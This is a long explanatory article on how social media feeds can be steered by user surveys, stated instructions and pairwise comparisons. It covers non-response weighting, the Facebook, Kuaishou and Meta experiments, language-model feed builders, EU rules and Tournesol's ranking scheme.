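One way to cope is to give the survey model the platform's existing predictions as inputs. The model then only has to learn which combinations of predicted likes, viewing time and so on go with a satisfied answer, and 100,000 examples may be plenty for that. This also gives engineers some evidence about how much a reply should count compared with a like, which behaviour alone didn't settle. They still have to decide how much weight to give the survey prediction.

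With this shortcut, a survey model that uses only predicted behaviour can't distinguish two videos with the same predicted behaviour, even if users would rate them very differently. Predictions of individual answers are also poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. They can still improve a feed, because the system picks a few dozen items from thousands and a slightly better average adds up over many sessions.

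### Correcting for who answers

If people who answer differ from people who don't, the average answer will be wrong however many answers come in. This is called non-response bias. In an invented example, a platform asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users whether they were satisfied. Ten percent of the heavy users answer, and 80% of those say yes. Only 2% of the light users answer, and 40% of those say yes.

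| | Asked | Answers | "Satisfied" | People each answer stands for | Estimated satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Light users | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 120 | 88 | | 1,200 |

The raw figure is 88 out of 120, or 73%. Heavy users are half of the people but give five-sixths of the answers. The platform corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the chance that such a person would give one, so a heavy user's answer counts for 10 people and a light user's for 50. The weighted figure is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

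The platform has to estimate how likely each user is to answer, usually with a second model. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, trained one network at Google to predict both whether a user would respond and how satisfied they would be. It made smaller errors on groups that seldom respond without doing worse on the others, and ranking with its predictions raised satisfaction in live tests. At TikTok, the number of surveys a user had already answered was among the most useful predictors of whether they would answer the next one. Yu and colleagues found that weighting improved predictions in the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. Given one video that drew "I don't like it" and one that didn't, the model ordered them correctly 86% of the time, up from 71%. They could test this only on people who had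 answered despite being unlikely to.

The correction works if heavy users who answer resemble heavy users who don't, and likewise for light users. This may not hold, because Traverse and colleagues found that people are more likely to respond when they are satisfied. Suppose that, within each group, satisfied users are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. The same 120 answers would then come from a population in which 67% of heavy users and only 25% of light users are satisfied. The true figure would be 46%, but the weighted survey estimate would still be 60%. A platform can weight for anything it knows about its users, but it doesn't know what those who didn't answer thought of the video.

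Weighting also doesn't help when people press any button to dismiss the question. Yu and colleagues list random answers as an unsolved problem.

### Asking whether a video matches a person's interests

Facebook's January 2026 account of its User True Interest Survey is one of the more detailed public descriptions of a survey model in use. Each day Facebook picks a random share of viewing sessions on Reels, its short-video feed, and asks users "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Facebook weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, converts them to yes or no, and uses them to train a small model whose inputs are the main ranking model's predictions and some features of the user and the video.

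Facebook had previously used rules of thumb to decide whether a video matched someone's interests. When the rules identified a match, surveyed users agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this figure, known as precision, to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, from 59.5% to 71.5%.

These figures fit together only if about 39% of the answers counted as a match, which makes it possible to work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 videos that users rated:

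| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified as a match | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly identified as a match | 191 | 151 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

A rule that always answered "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules, though the old rules did find some matches. The new model is clearly better, but it had the advantage of training on answers to the same question Facebook used to grade it. It still misses a third of the videos that people would say match their interests.

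Facebook uses the prediction to gather candidate videos and to rank them. In the final ranking, videos with a high predicted match move up slightly and those with a low one move down. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Facebook also reports that users were more likely to keep coming back, but gives no figure. People saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular. This is encouraging because a platform that ranks by clicks has little reason to find each niche's enthusiasts.

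### Keeping rare answers from being drowned out

Kuaishou's system, EASQ, puts the survey answers directly into the main ranking model. While a video plays, the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen, and users can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". They see it only after watching for at least seven seconds or reaching the halfway point. Li and colleagues reasonably want every answer to rest on a real viewing experience, but this means Kuaishou rarely asks people who liked a video so little that they swiped it away at once.

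If Kuaishou mixed the survey answers into its usual training data, they would have almost no effect, because there are thousands of clicks and views for each answer. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own set of parameters. These form a small add-on to the main model, which turns its inputs into an internal summary of the user and the video. The add-on uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique engineers first used to adjust language models with less computation. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full table of weights has 262,144 entries, while an add-on of rank 8 needs 8,192.

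The system adds the two summaries and passes the sum to two branches, one that predicts behaviour and one that predicts satisfaction. Both branches can use the whole sum, but training on behaviour changes only the main model's summary, and training on survey answers changes only the add-on. This prevents the few survey answers from disrupting the main model and the many clicks from overwriting what the add-on has learned.

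So far the survey has affected only the information that the main ranking receives. To change the ranking more directly, Li and colleagues adapt direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. They take a video that a user found satisfying and one that the user didn't. Let y₊ and y₋ be the main branch's scores for the two videos, and s₊ and s₋ the satisfaction branch's scores. The loss, which training tries to make small, is:

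loss = −log σ( 0.1 × log[ (y₊/y₋) / (s₊/s₋) ] )

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the satisfaction branch scores the better video twice as high as the worse one, but the main branch scores it only 1.2 times as high. The loss is then 0.719. It falls to 0.693 if the main branch also reaches a ratio of 2, and to 0.659 at a ratio of 4, so training keeps raising the better video relative to the worse one. When Li and colleagues gave this loss too much weight, the ranking got worse.

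After training, Kuaishou ranks videos by the main branch alone. This makes the survey's role harder to inspect than at TikTok, where someone could in principle look up the weight on each survey answer.

Li and colleagues also checked the answers against behaviour. People had interacted less than they usually do with videos they marked "Dissatisfied" and more with videos they marked "Satisfied", which is good evidence that they weren't pressing at random. But the survey is useful only when answers and behaviour disagree, and a check based on agreement between the two can't show that the answers are right in those cases.

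The live test ran for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in each of two parts of the service:

| Change from the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Kuaishou seems to have kept the system, since *DrEM* (August 2026) treats EASQ as a production-grade baseline for further improvements. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), also from Kuaishou, instead trains on behaviour alone but gives extra weight to videos on which the behavioural signals conflict, for example when the model predicts a long watch but no like. It uses questionnaires only to check the result, and reports that the result agrees better with what users say. An advantage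 of keeping the answers for checking is that a measure is harder to game when nobody trains on it.

### Who chooses the question

Users supply the answers, but the company writes the question and decides whether to act on them. Critics can fairly object that the company will choose a convenient question and keep the resulting signal only if it makes people use the app more, so the survey will be just another way to maximise engagement.

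There is direct evidence for this objection. In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and ranked those posts lower. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that this reduced objectionable content but also the number of times people opened Facebook. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable content in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions, and Facebook approved the change. A spokesman said that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

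Companies also have wide discretion over how they word the question. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms trying different questions until they find one whose answers match a quality measure they already have, and note that an innocuous question can help justify a controversial change. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, so the answers don't separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has dealt with the same problem by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

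Meta has compared survey questions by how well the answers predict whether people come back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 199,000 answers from 18 countries. Some users said whether a video was worth their time, some said how well it matched their interests, and some said how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model using only past behaviour correctly predicted next-day return 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the other two questions made no significant difference (78.0% for "worth your time" and 78.2% for interests).

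Unsurprisingly, asking people whether they will return helps predict whether they do. The more important result is that knowing whether a video was worth someone's time added almost nothing to Meta's ability to predict whether they would be back the next day. If a company judges questions by retention, it will pick the one about returning, which concerns what the company wants rather than what the user values. The guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, for instance, might truthfully say that he is very likely to come back for more potato chips.

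Still, the questions overlap a good deal. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about "worth your time" across users and types of content. When Meta used predicted answers about returning to adjust its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The drop in reports probably means the feed improved, even if the aim was to get users to return.

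Defenders of surveys can also reply that satisfaction and retention rose together in the tests at Facebook and Kuaishou, so a company doesn't have to choose between them. TikTok has also found that the share of users who say they like their videos closely tracks its number of daily users. After it launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These drops are better evidence than a rise in survey scores, because the model was trained on survey answers, and reports and dislikes are separate measures.

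The conflict may also look worse in short tests than it is. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook once removed some of its quality measures, such as those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. The fall in sessions from the "bad for the world" model might also have reversed over time, in which case Facebook weakened a change that would have been good for its business as well.

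The tests show that it is possible to raise both satisfaction and retention, but I doubt that they justify concluding much more. They lasted one or two weeks at Kuaishou and in the *Retentive Relevance* experiment, and they measured satisfaction one video at a time. Kuaishou deliberately asks about the immediate experience, so someone who laughs at forty prank clips can honestly press "Satisfied" after each one and still regret the evening. Some platforms ask about a whole session at the start of the next one, which should catch more of this regret, and users who could give instructions in their own words might mention it unprompted. But broader measures are hard to improve. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major ranking change in 2018, it found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

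Published tests are also a biased sample. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that make users more satisfied, and only 40 of them also raise retention. If it launches those 40 and writes papers about them, satisfaction and retention will rise together in every published test, even though retention didn't rise in the other 60. Companies rarely publish tests like those 60. The "bad for the world" result came out because reporters at The New York Times saw the internal summary.

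## The case for letting users say what their feed should do

A user may have wishes about her feed as a whole, such as fewer prank clips late at night or more news from her own town. Rating videos one by one is a slow way to express these wishes, and it can't express a wish for something the feed has never shown her. Several research groups therefore propose letting users state general aims for the ranking to follow.

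A stated aim can also clarify ambiguous behaviour. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness because the reading looked like interest. The reader would need only one sentence to say they no longer want them.

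Letting users state their aims also frees them to use the service as they like. Shirali's music listener could teach the app only by turning down songs she enjoyed. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user of a feed built from written instructions who was glad to like and reply to posts without worrying about what the feed would do next. Another participant followed some academics mainly out of courtesy, which does no harm if follows don't determine what appears in the feed.

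Until recently, users had to translate such aims into rules. On Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, tools such as Skyfeed and Graze use keywords and filters. One participant in El Malki and colleagues' study compared this to writing Boolean operators. Another had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics and still saw it. A language model can instead read an instruction such as "my colleagues' research, but not their politics" and judge each post against it.

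Language models can also translate a recommender's internal representations into words. Recommenders represent items as coordinates, with similar items close together, so a photo of the actor Colman Domingo's outfit lies near a menswear video by his stylist. According to an Instagram statement reposted by the Civic Tech Field Guide, a language model can now name such a cluster in terms people understand. Users can then read which interests the system has inferred and correct them.

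### Ranking posts by the values they express

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose which values their feed should promote. They use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sets out 19 basic values that people in many cultures recognise, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thought, tend to conflict. The method has three steps:

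1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a post with its images and links and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6.
2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more).
3. The system sorts the posts by the weighted sum of their ratings.

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

This is the same kind of sum as X's ranking score, but each v is a rating of the post rather than a prediction about the viewer, and the user sets the weights. Suppose she gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and wealth −1, and leaves the other sixteen at zero (the posts and ratings are invented):

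| | Caring | Achievement | Wealth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours clean up after a flood | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A colleague wins a well-paid fellowship | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A stranger shows off a sports car | 0 | 2 | 5 | −4 |

The model's ratings seem good enough for this. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled, the model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single human rater differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

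In the first of two experiments, 141 X users in the United States filled in a 57-item questionnaire measuring how much they prioritised each value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then took about 270 posts from each participant's "For You" feed and ranked them by one of that person's top values. Participants saw the top 20 posts beside the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and chose which feed contained more of that value. They did this for four values and were right 76.1% of the time. They were right 89.7% of the time for caring, but 47.1% of the time for not upsetting others, which is no better than guessing.

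In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched the feed change. Some could move only one slider, others up to five or all 19. Participants then picked out their own feed from a pair 63.4% of the time. The rate was 72.6% for those who had changed one slider and 61.5% for those who had changed more.

Guessing alone would give 50%, so these percentages overstate how often people recognised the feed. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise it, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment and 27% in the second. The experiments also mainly measured whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they wanted to read it.

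The sliders produced a very different order from X's, with a correlation of 0.06 between the two on a scale from −1 to 1. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see, but the correlation alone doesn't show that, since a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero. The values each order favored are stronger evidence. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's order, while the users' settings gave the biggest boost to posts about the welfare of others.

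The experiment also raises a problem with using a questionnaire instead of sliders. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the same person's questionnaire answers. People who value tradition in their own lives, for example, may not want to read about it every day.

### Interviewing users about the feed they want

Users can't express conditions with sliders, such as wanting more caring only in political posts. They can in free text, but they tend to write too little, a problem Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. Someone who asks for funny posts often hasn't considered how much sarcasm she can stand. One participant asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was.

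Librarians know this problem well. A reader's first request at the desk is often vague, so the librarian asks questions until they have worked out together what the reader needs. Popowski and colleagues gave this job to a language model, GPT-5, which interviews the user in three stages:

1. **Purpose.** What should the posts do for the user? She may want practical tips, breaking news or something soothing.
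2. **Relevance.** Which topics belong in the feed, and where are the edges? A science enthusiast may want astronomy but nothing about human biology.
3. **Quality.** What tone, framing and emotional effect does she want, and what would spoil a post that is otherwise on topic?

The model asks one question at a time and offers examples. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. Once the model has enough information, it moves to the next stage. At the end it writes a specification of which posts should score near 1, which are merely acceptable and which must get 0. The model expanded one user's two sentences about unbiased, well-sourced news into a page of instructions that favoured calm wording and links to sources and penalised partisan takes.

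The feed builder applies the specification in two passes. It first removes posts that are irrelevant or that the user has ruled out, then ranks the rest. When Popowski and colleagues tried to do both at once, posts on ruled-out topics could still score highly because they had other qualities the user liked.

The researchers tested the interview on 400 people in the United States. Everyone first gave a baseline description of a feed, with minimal guidance. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to the interview or to a manual form. The form's instructions covered much the same things as the interview, including purpose, topics, mood and what to avoid, but people using it wrote the description alone. Each participant then compared two feeds of Bluesky posts, one based on each of their descriptions, without being told which was which.

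| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Manual form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The form barely helped. Many people changed little in their descriptions, and several thought they had received the same feed twice. The interview helped more, though the improvement in individual posts was modest. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in the baseline, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that means about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

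Strong preferences both for and against the new feed were also more common with the interview than with the form, and fewer people were indifferent. Some people who preferred their baseline found the interview feed repetitive. One had asked for *Star Wars* posts in both descriptions and got fewer of them after the interview, apparently because the additional requirements diluted the main one. The feed builder had at most 20,000 posts to choose from, so a feed with a narrow specification could easily run out of good ones. A larger pool of posts would help, as would an interviewer that could check what was available before asking for ever finer distinctions.

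The interviewed group also rated even their baseline feeds lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them think about what they wanted. But participants often repeated the interviewing model's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them, so some preferences in the final specification came from the model.

Popowski and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on and favoured it. The form group provides a partial check on this, because they had also made a second attempt and the interview still did better. The two groups reported similar mental effort, and the interviewed group felt slightly less frustrated.

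### Living with a feed made to order

Both of these studies measured reactions within a single session. El Malki and colleagues followed people for longer, a median of 11 days, though they had only 15 participants, of whom 14 were academics. Their system, Bonsai, builds a Bluesky feed in four stages:

1. **Planning.** A language model turns the user's description into suggested sources and rules about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of them.
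2. **Sourcing.** The system collects recent posts from the chosen accounts, feeds, hashtags and searches.
3. **Curating.** The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules. Posts that match a "never show" rule get 0 and disappear, while those the user wants "less often" get 1 or 2.
4. **Ranking.** The system combines three orderings, by relevance, recency and popularity, with an emphasis that the user picks.

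The participants built 36 feeds. Seven raters checked posts from 14 of them and judged 70% to be relevant or better. They thought the rules should have kept out another 7%.

Four participants put in a lot of work and thought it worthwhile. Five made a few edits and then decided that further improvement wasn't worth the effort. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. One participant said that a better feed would save time but would also take time to build.

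Some wishes were also hard to put into words. One participant tried and failed to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when others couldn't tune the conflict out. Several wanted to point to posts they liked instead of describing them. El Malki and colleagues conclude that feeds should probably combine users' instructions with data about their behaviour.

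### The controls now on offer

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" already shows users a list of topics that Meta's system has inferred from their behaviour, and lets them add or remove topics. Tapping a topic brings up examples of the videos it covers, as Social Media Today described when the feature reached all American users of Reels in December 2025. Instagram extended it to Feed and Explore in June 2026, according to *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026), a report for a Ukrainian news site.

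Facebook launched its own "Your Algorithm" on 13 October 2026. Users can describe their interests in their own words. They can also mark a post as interesting or not, and Facebook may then ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

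Other companies offer something similar. Google Discover introduced controls in August 2026 and Substack in October 2026, and Threads lets people address its algorithm in a public post. TikTok has topic controls and keyword filters, but says the topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

In Bonsai, a user's instructions determine what gets into her feed and largely determine its order. On Facebook, a user's instructions are one input among many, and the company decides how much they count. The success of research systems like Bonsai is therefore only indirect evidence that the commercial ones work.

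### Effort and foresight

A reasonable objection is that few people will say what their feed should do, even if they can. El Malki and colleagues accept that many customisation tools have remained niche, and most of their volunteers, who had signed up to try a feed builder, soon stopped adjusting their feeds.

Plain language does reduce the effort. One participant with long experience of the older tools said that Bonsai produced an almost finished feed in five minutes, when it used to take hours. Not everyone has to write instructions, either. Popowski and colleagues note that Bluesky users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users, so one person's work can serve many others. A platform could also use the instructions it receives to improve the feeds of people who never write any, though it would then face the same non-response bias as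 a survey.

The objection that people can't foresee what they will want is harder to answer. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, people filled in a form that set out what to think about, and their feeds still hardly improved. People tend to plan for the posts they hope to see and forget to rule out the ones that would annoy them. The interview partly corrects this by raising cases they hadn't considered, but it can't cover them all.

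Defenders can reply that an instruction doesn't need to be right the first time. The sliders let people watch the feed change as they adjusted it, and Bonsai's users regenerated their feeds 103 times in total. If people find it easier to react to a post than to imagine one, a good control should let them revise their instructions after seeing the results. But this makes it more important to interpret their reactions correctly, since a user who clicks on an unwanted post may have changed her mind or may only have given in to a passing impulse.

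### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Suppose a feed ranks items by predicted engagement, and for one user disaster videos score 3 and local news scores 2 (all figures here are invented). She asks for fewer disaster videos, so the system subtracts 1.5 from their score, which puts local news first. A month later the system has halved the weight of her request, and disaster videos rank first again with a score of 2.25. The same could happen at full weight if she watched a few of them to the end and their predicted engagement rose to 3.8, for a final score of 2.3. In both cases her request no longer changes which item ranks first, and she has no way of knowing when or why it stopped working.

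Some users already suspect that this happens. One participant in El Malki and colleagues' study had repeatedly told Twitter to show less of something and seen no change, and another had the same complaint about Bluesky. But a third thought Twitter's "not interested" button worked well.

Companies have a fair argument for letting users' instructions weaken over time. People change their minds but rarely update their settings. Someone who asked not to see football during a dull season may be following every match by the World Cup, and a permanent ban would serve her badly.

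Trattner's answer is to distinguish between kinds of request. Showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different things, and the user should be able to choose among them. A soft "show less" can adapt to later behaviour, provided that its meaning is clear. For the rest, he proposes three requirements:

- An explicit pause or removal stays in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article doesn't cancel it.
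- Users can suspend a single inferred interest while keeping the others, without having to reset the whole feed.
- The platform explains how it will choose recommendations afterwards, including what will fill the gap.

The research systems show that the first of these is feasible. Bonsai deletes posts that match a "never show" rule, and Popowski and colleagues' feed builder removes excluded topics before it ranks anything, so excluded posts can't reappear however well they would score otherwise. A weighted sum can't guarantee this, because a large enough positive term outweighs a negative one. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a disaster video. Classifiers will make mistakes, and Trattner wants platforms to show users how they interpreted a request so that users can correct any misreading.

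His requirements would also be easy to audit. A tester could exclude a topic, keep using the feed and record whether the topic returns before the agreed date.

### Defaults and the law

Even a control that works perfectly does nothing for people who never use it, so the default still matters. *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals for lawmakers and companies, covers both controls and defaults. It was published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University. It recommends that platforms give users easy ways to say which kinds of items to recommend or block, and honour those choices. It also recommends that every platform offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of which aims at long-term user value, meaning what people want for themselves when they think ahead. That recommender would be the default for minors.

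Long-term value is hard to measure, and a company could define it as whatever brings people back next month. The institute therefore also asks platforms to disclose how they measure it and to keep some users on an older version of the feed for a year or more, which would show the slow effects of changes.

European law requires some of this. As Trattner explains, Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. But a feed without profiling, such as a chronological one, doesn't necessarily serve users' stated aims or long-term value, and neither article sets how long a user's instruction must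 last.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer. They recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when assessing whether platforms have met their duty to protect minors. Trattner would like the same principle to apply to adults, and sees an opportunity in the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission was still preparing in November 2026.

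## Learning a ranking rule from pairwise comparisons

Several people who tried Bonsai would rather have pointed to posts they liked than described them. Pairwise comparisons let people do something close to that, by choosing which of two items they prefer. From enough of these choices, a program can work out a rule for ranking other items, including ones nobody has compared. Researchers have used this method to learn people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, who should be saved from a runaway trolley, and which charities should get surplus food.

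### Why compare instead of rate

To rate a video out of ten, a viewer has to decide what a seven means and stick to it, and another viewer's seven may mean something else. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a maths video with extremely rigorous reviewers, which might score lower for reliability than a sloppier video on a topic with more forgiving reviewers. People also overuse the ends of a scale. If someone gives a 10 to every video she enjoys, her ratings can't show which of them should come first, and a recommender mostly needs information about the top few. If she compares videos in pairs instead, she doesn't need a scale and can't put every video first.

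Comparing is easier in that sense, but it takes more work, because she has to have watched both videos and keep them both in mind. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Benefits of Diversity* that the extra effort may lead to better judgements. Deciding which of two good explainers deserves a wider audience takes more thought than rating a climate-denial video as harmful, and the answer is more informative. Most of the published studies they cite favour comparisons.

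Their own advice is to collect both ratings and comparisons. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, whose score they learn from the data, so both kinds of answer fit one formula. In some of their simulations, a comparison took eight times as much effort as a rating, and getting the best items right mattered most. The simulated user first gave ratings, which produced a rough order, and then compared mostly items near the top. With the largest effort budget, the estimated scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the true ones when she gave only ratings or only comparisons, and over 0.9 when she gave both. But that budget was enough for 12,500 comparisons of 100 items, which no real person would make, and the gains were smaller on smaller budgets. When both kinds of question took the same effort and all items mattered equally, it made little difference which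 kind the user answered.

### From answers to weights

The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each item a score s, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The formula therefore allows for people sometimes choosing the item they like less, which is more likely when the two scores are close.

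If every item had a separate score, the answers would reveal nothing about tomorrow's videos. The program therefore describes each item by its features and learns a weight for each feature. Suppose a user's weights are 1.2 for informativeness and 0.4 for entertainment:

| | Informativeness | Entertainment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2 | 1 | 1.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Item B | 1 | 3 | 1.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 |

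A scores 0.4 higher, so there is a 60% chance that she prefers it. The same two weights can rank any item with known features. The score is a weighted sum, like X's ranking score, but the weights come from the user's choices rather than from an engineer.

Fitting the weights means finding the ones that make her answers as probable as possible. A program can start from a guess and correct it after each answer, in proportion to how far off its prediction was. Suppose the program gave A a 60% chance and she picks B, so the prediction was off by 0.6. A has one more point of informativeness than B and two fewer of entertainment. With a step size of 0.1, the program lowers the first weight by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06 and raises the second by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12. The weights are now 1.14 and 0.52, and the predicted chance of A falls to about 53%. The program goes through all the answers many times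 until the weights settle.

Most versions also pull the weights slightly towards zero. Otherwise, if a user always picked the more informative item, the weight on informativeness would grow without limit. Fageot and colleagues prove that, with this pull, exactly one set of weights is best, and that changing an answer in an item's favour never lowers its score relative to the item it was compared with.

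### Choosing the next question

People will answer a few dozen comparisons at most, so the choice of comparisons matters. In active learning, the program uses the answers so far to choose the next comparison.

Suppose the program has narrowed a user's weights down to two equally likely sets. The first is the set above, and the second reverses it, with 0.4 for informativeness and 1.2 for entertainment. The program could ask her to compare A with an item C that scores 3 and 2. C is better on both features, and she has an 83% chance of picking it under either set, so her answer would not change how likely each set is. Comparing A with B is far more useful, because she has a 60% chance of picking A under the first set and only 12% under the second. If she picks A, the first set becomes five times as likely as the second.

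A common method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, applies this idea to many possible sets of weights at once. It looks for a question on which plausible sets of weights give confident but conflicting predictions. The question with the least predictable answer can be a poor choice, because if every plausible set of weights gives each option a 50% chance, the answer reveals almost nothing about which set is right.

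### Tournesol

The main attempt to build a recommender from comparisons is Tournesol, an open-source project run by a Swiss association. Volunteers compare two YouTube videos and move a slider towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. Their answers are therefore closer to judgements about what is good for everyone than to preferences about what they would like to watch themselves. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as "reliable and not misleading", "layman-friendly" and "entertaining and relaxing". Visitors can set how much each criterion counts in the recommendations they see.

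At first, Tournesol used the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, which expects a plain choice between two items. With that formula, leaving the slider in the middle had the same effect as not answering, though it usually means that the two videos are about equally good. The system that has run the site since September 2023, which Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solidago*, uses a generalised version that predicts where the slider will end up. If a volunteer's scores for two videos differ by d, the expected position on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 10 is:

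10 × (coth d − 1/d)

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. A gap of 1 predicts a position of about 3, and a gap of 3 predicts about 7. If the gap is 3 and the volunteer moves the slider only to 5, the gap shrinks, even though she favoured the video that was already ahead. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that, because the slider has a fixed range, adding or changing one comparison can move her scores only by a limited amount.

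Each volunteer now has a personal score for every video she has compared. Combining these scores is harder, because anyone can join and one person could open a thousand accounts. Tournesol does it in four steps:

1. **Trust.** Someone with an email address from an organisation where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization, gets a trust score of 1. Others can gain trust if existing members vouch for them. A fully trusted member who vouches for one person passes on 0.13, and one who vouches for five people passes on 0.08 to each.
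2. **Voting rights.** Accounts without trust get a small vote, but there is a cap on how much voting power they can have beyond their trust. For each video the cap is 2 votes plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who compared it.
3. **A common scale.** Volunteers use the slider differently, and some compare only excellent videos. The system adjusts everyone's scores to match those of up to 100 very active members with enough trust.
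4. **Combination.** The final score is roughly the 20th percentile of the personal scores, weighted by voting rights, with a pull towards zero when few people have compared the video.

Suppose ten fully trusted members and 100 fake accounts publicly compare the same video. The fake accounts share at most 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 votes, so each gets 0.03 of a vote. Ten thousand fake accounts would still share 3 votes.

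The last step limits the effect of each vote. Hoang and colleagues prove that one full vote can move a video's combined score by at most 0.1, however extreme the voter's opinion. The site then converts the score to a scale from −100 to 100. If no trusted member has compared a video, a large group of fake accounts with 2 votes in total could raise its score from 0 to about 20 at most.

Using the 20th percentile instead of the average also favours videos that nearly everyone thinks are good. Suppose half the voters give one video a 3 and the other half give it −1, while everyone gives a second video 0.8. The first video has the higher average, 1 against 0.8, but its 20th percentile is −1, so the second video ranks higher. This stops a passionate half of the membership from pushing its favourites to the top when the other half dislikes them.

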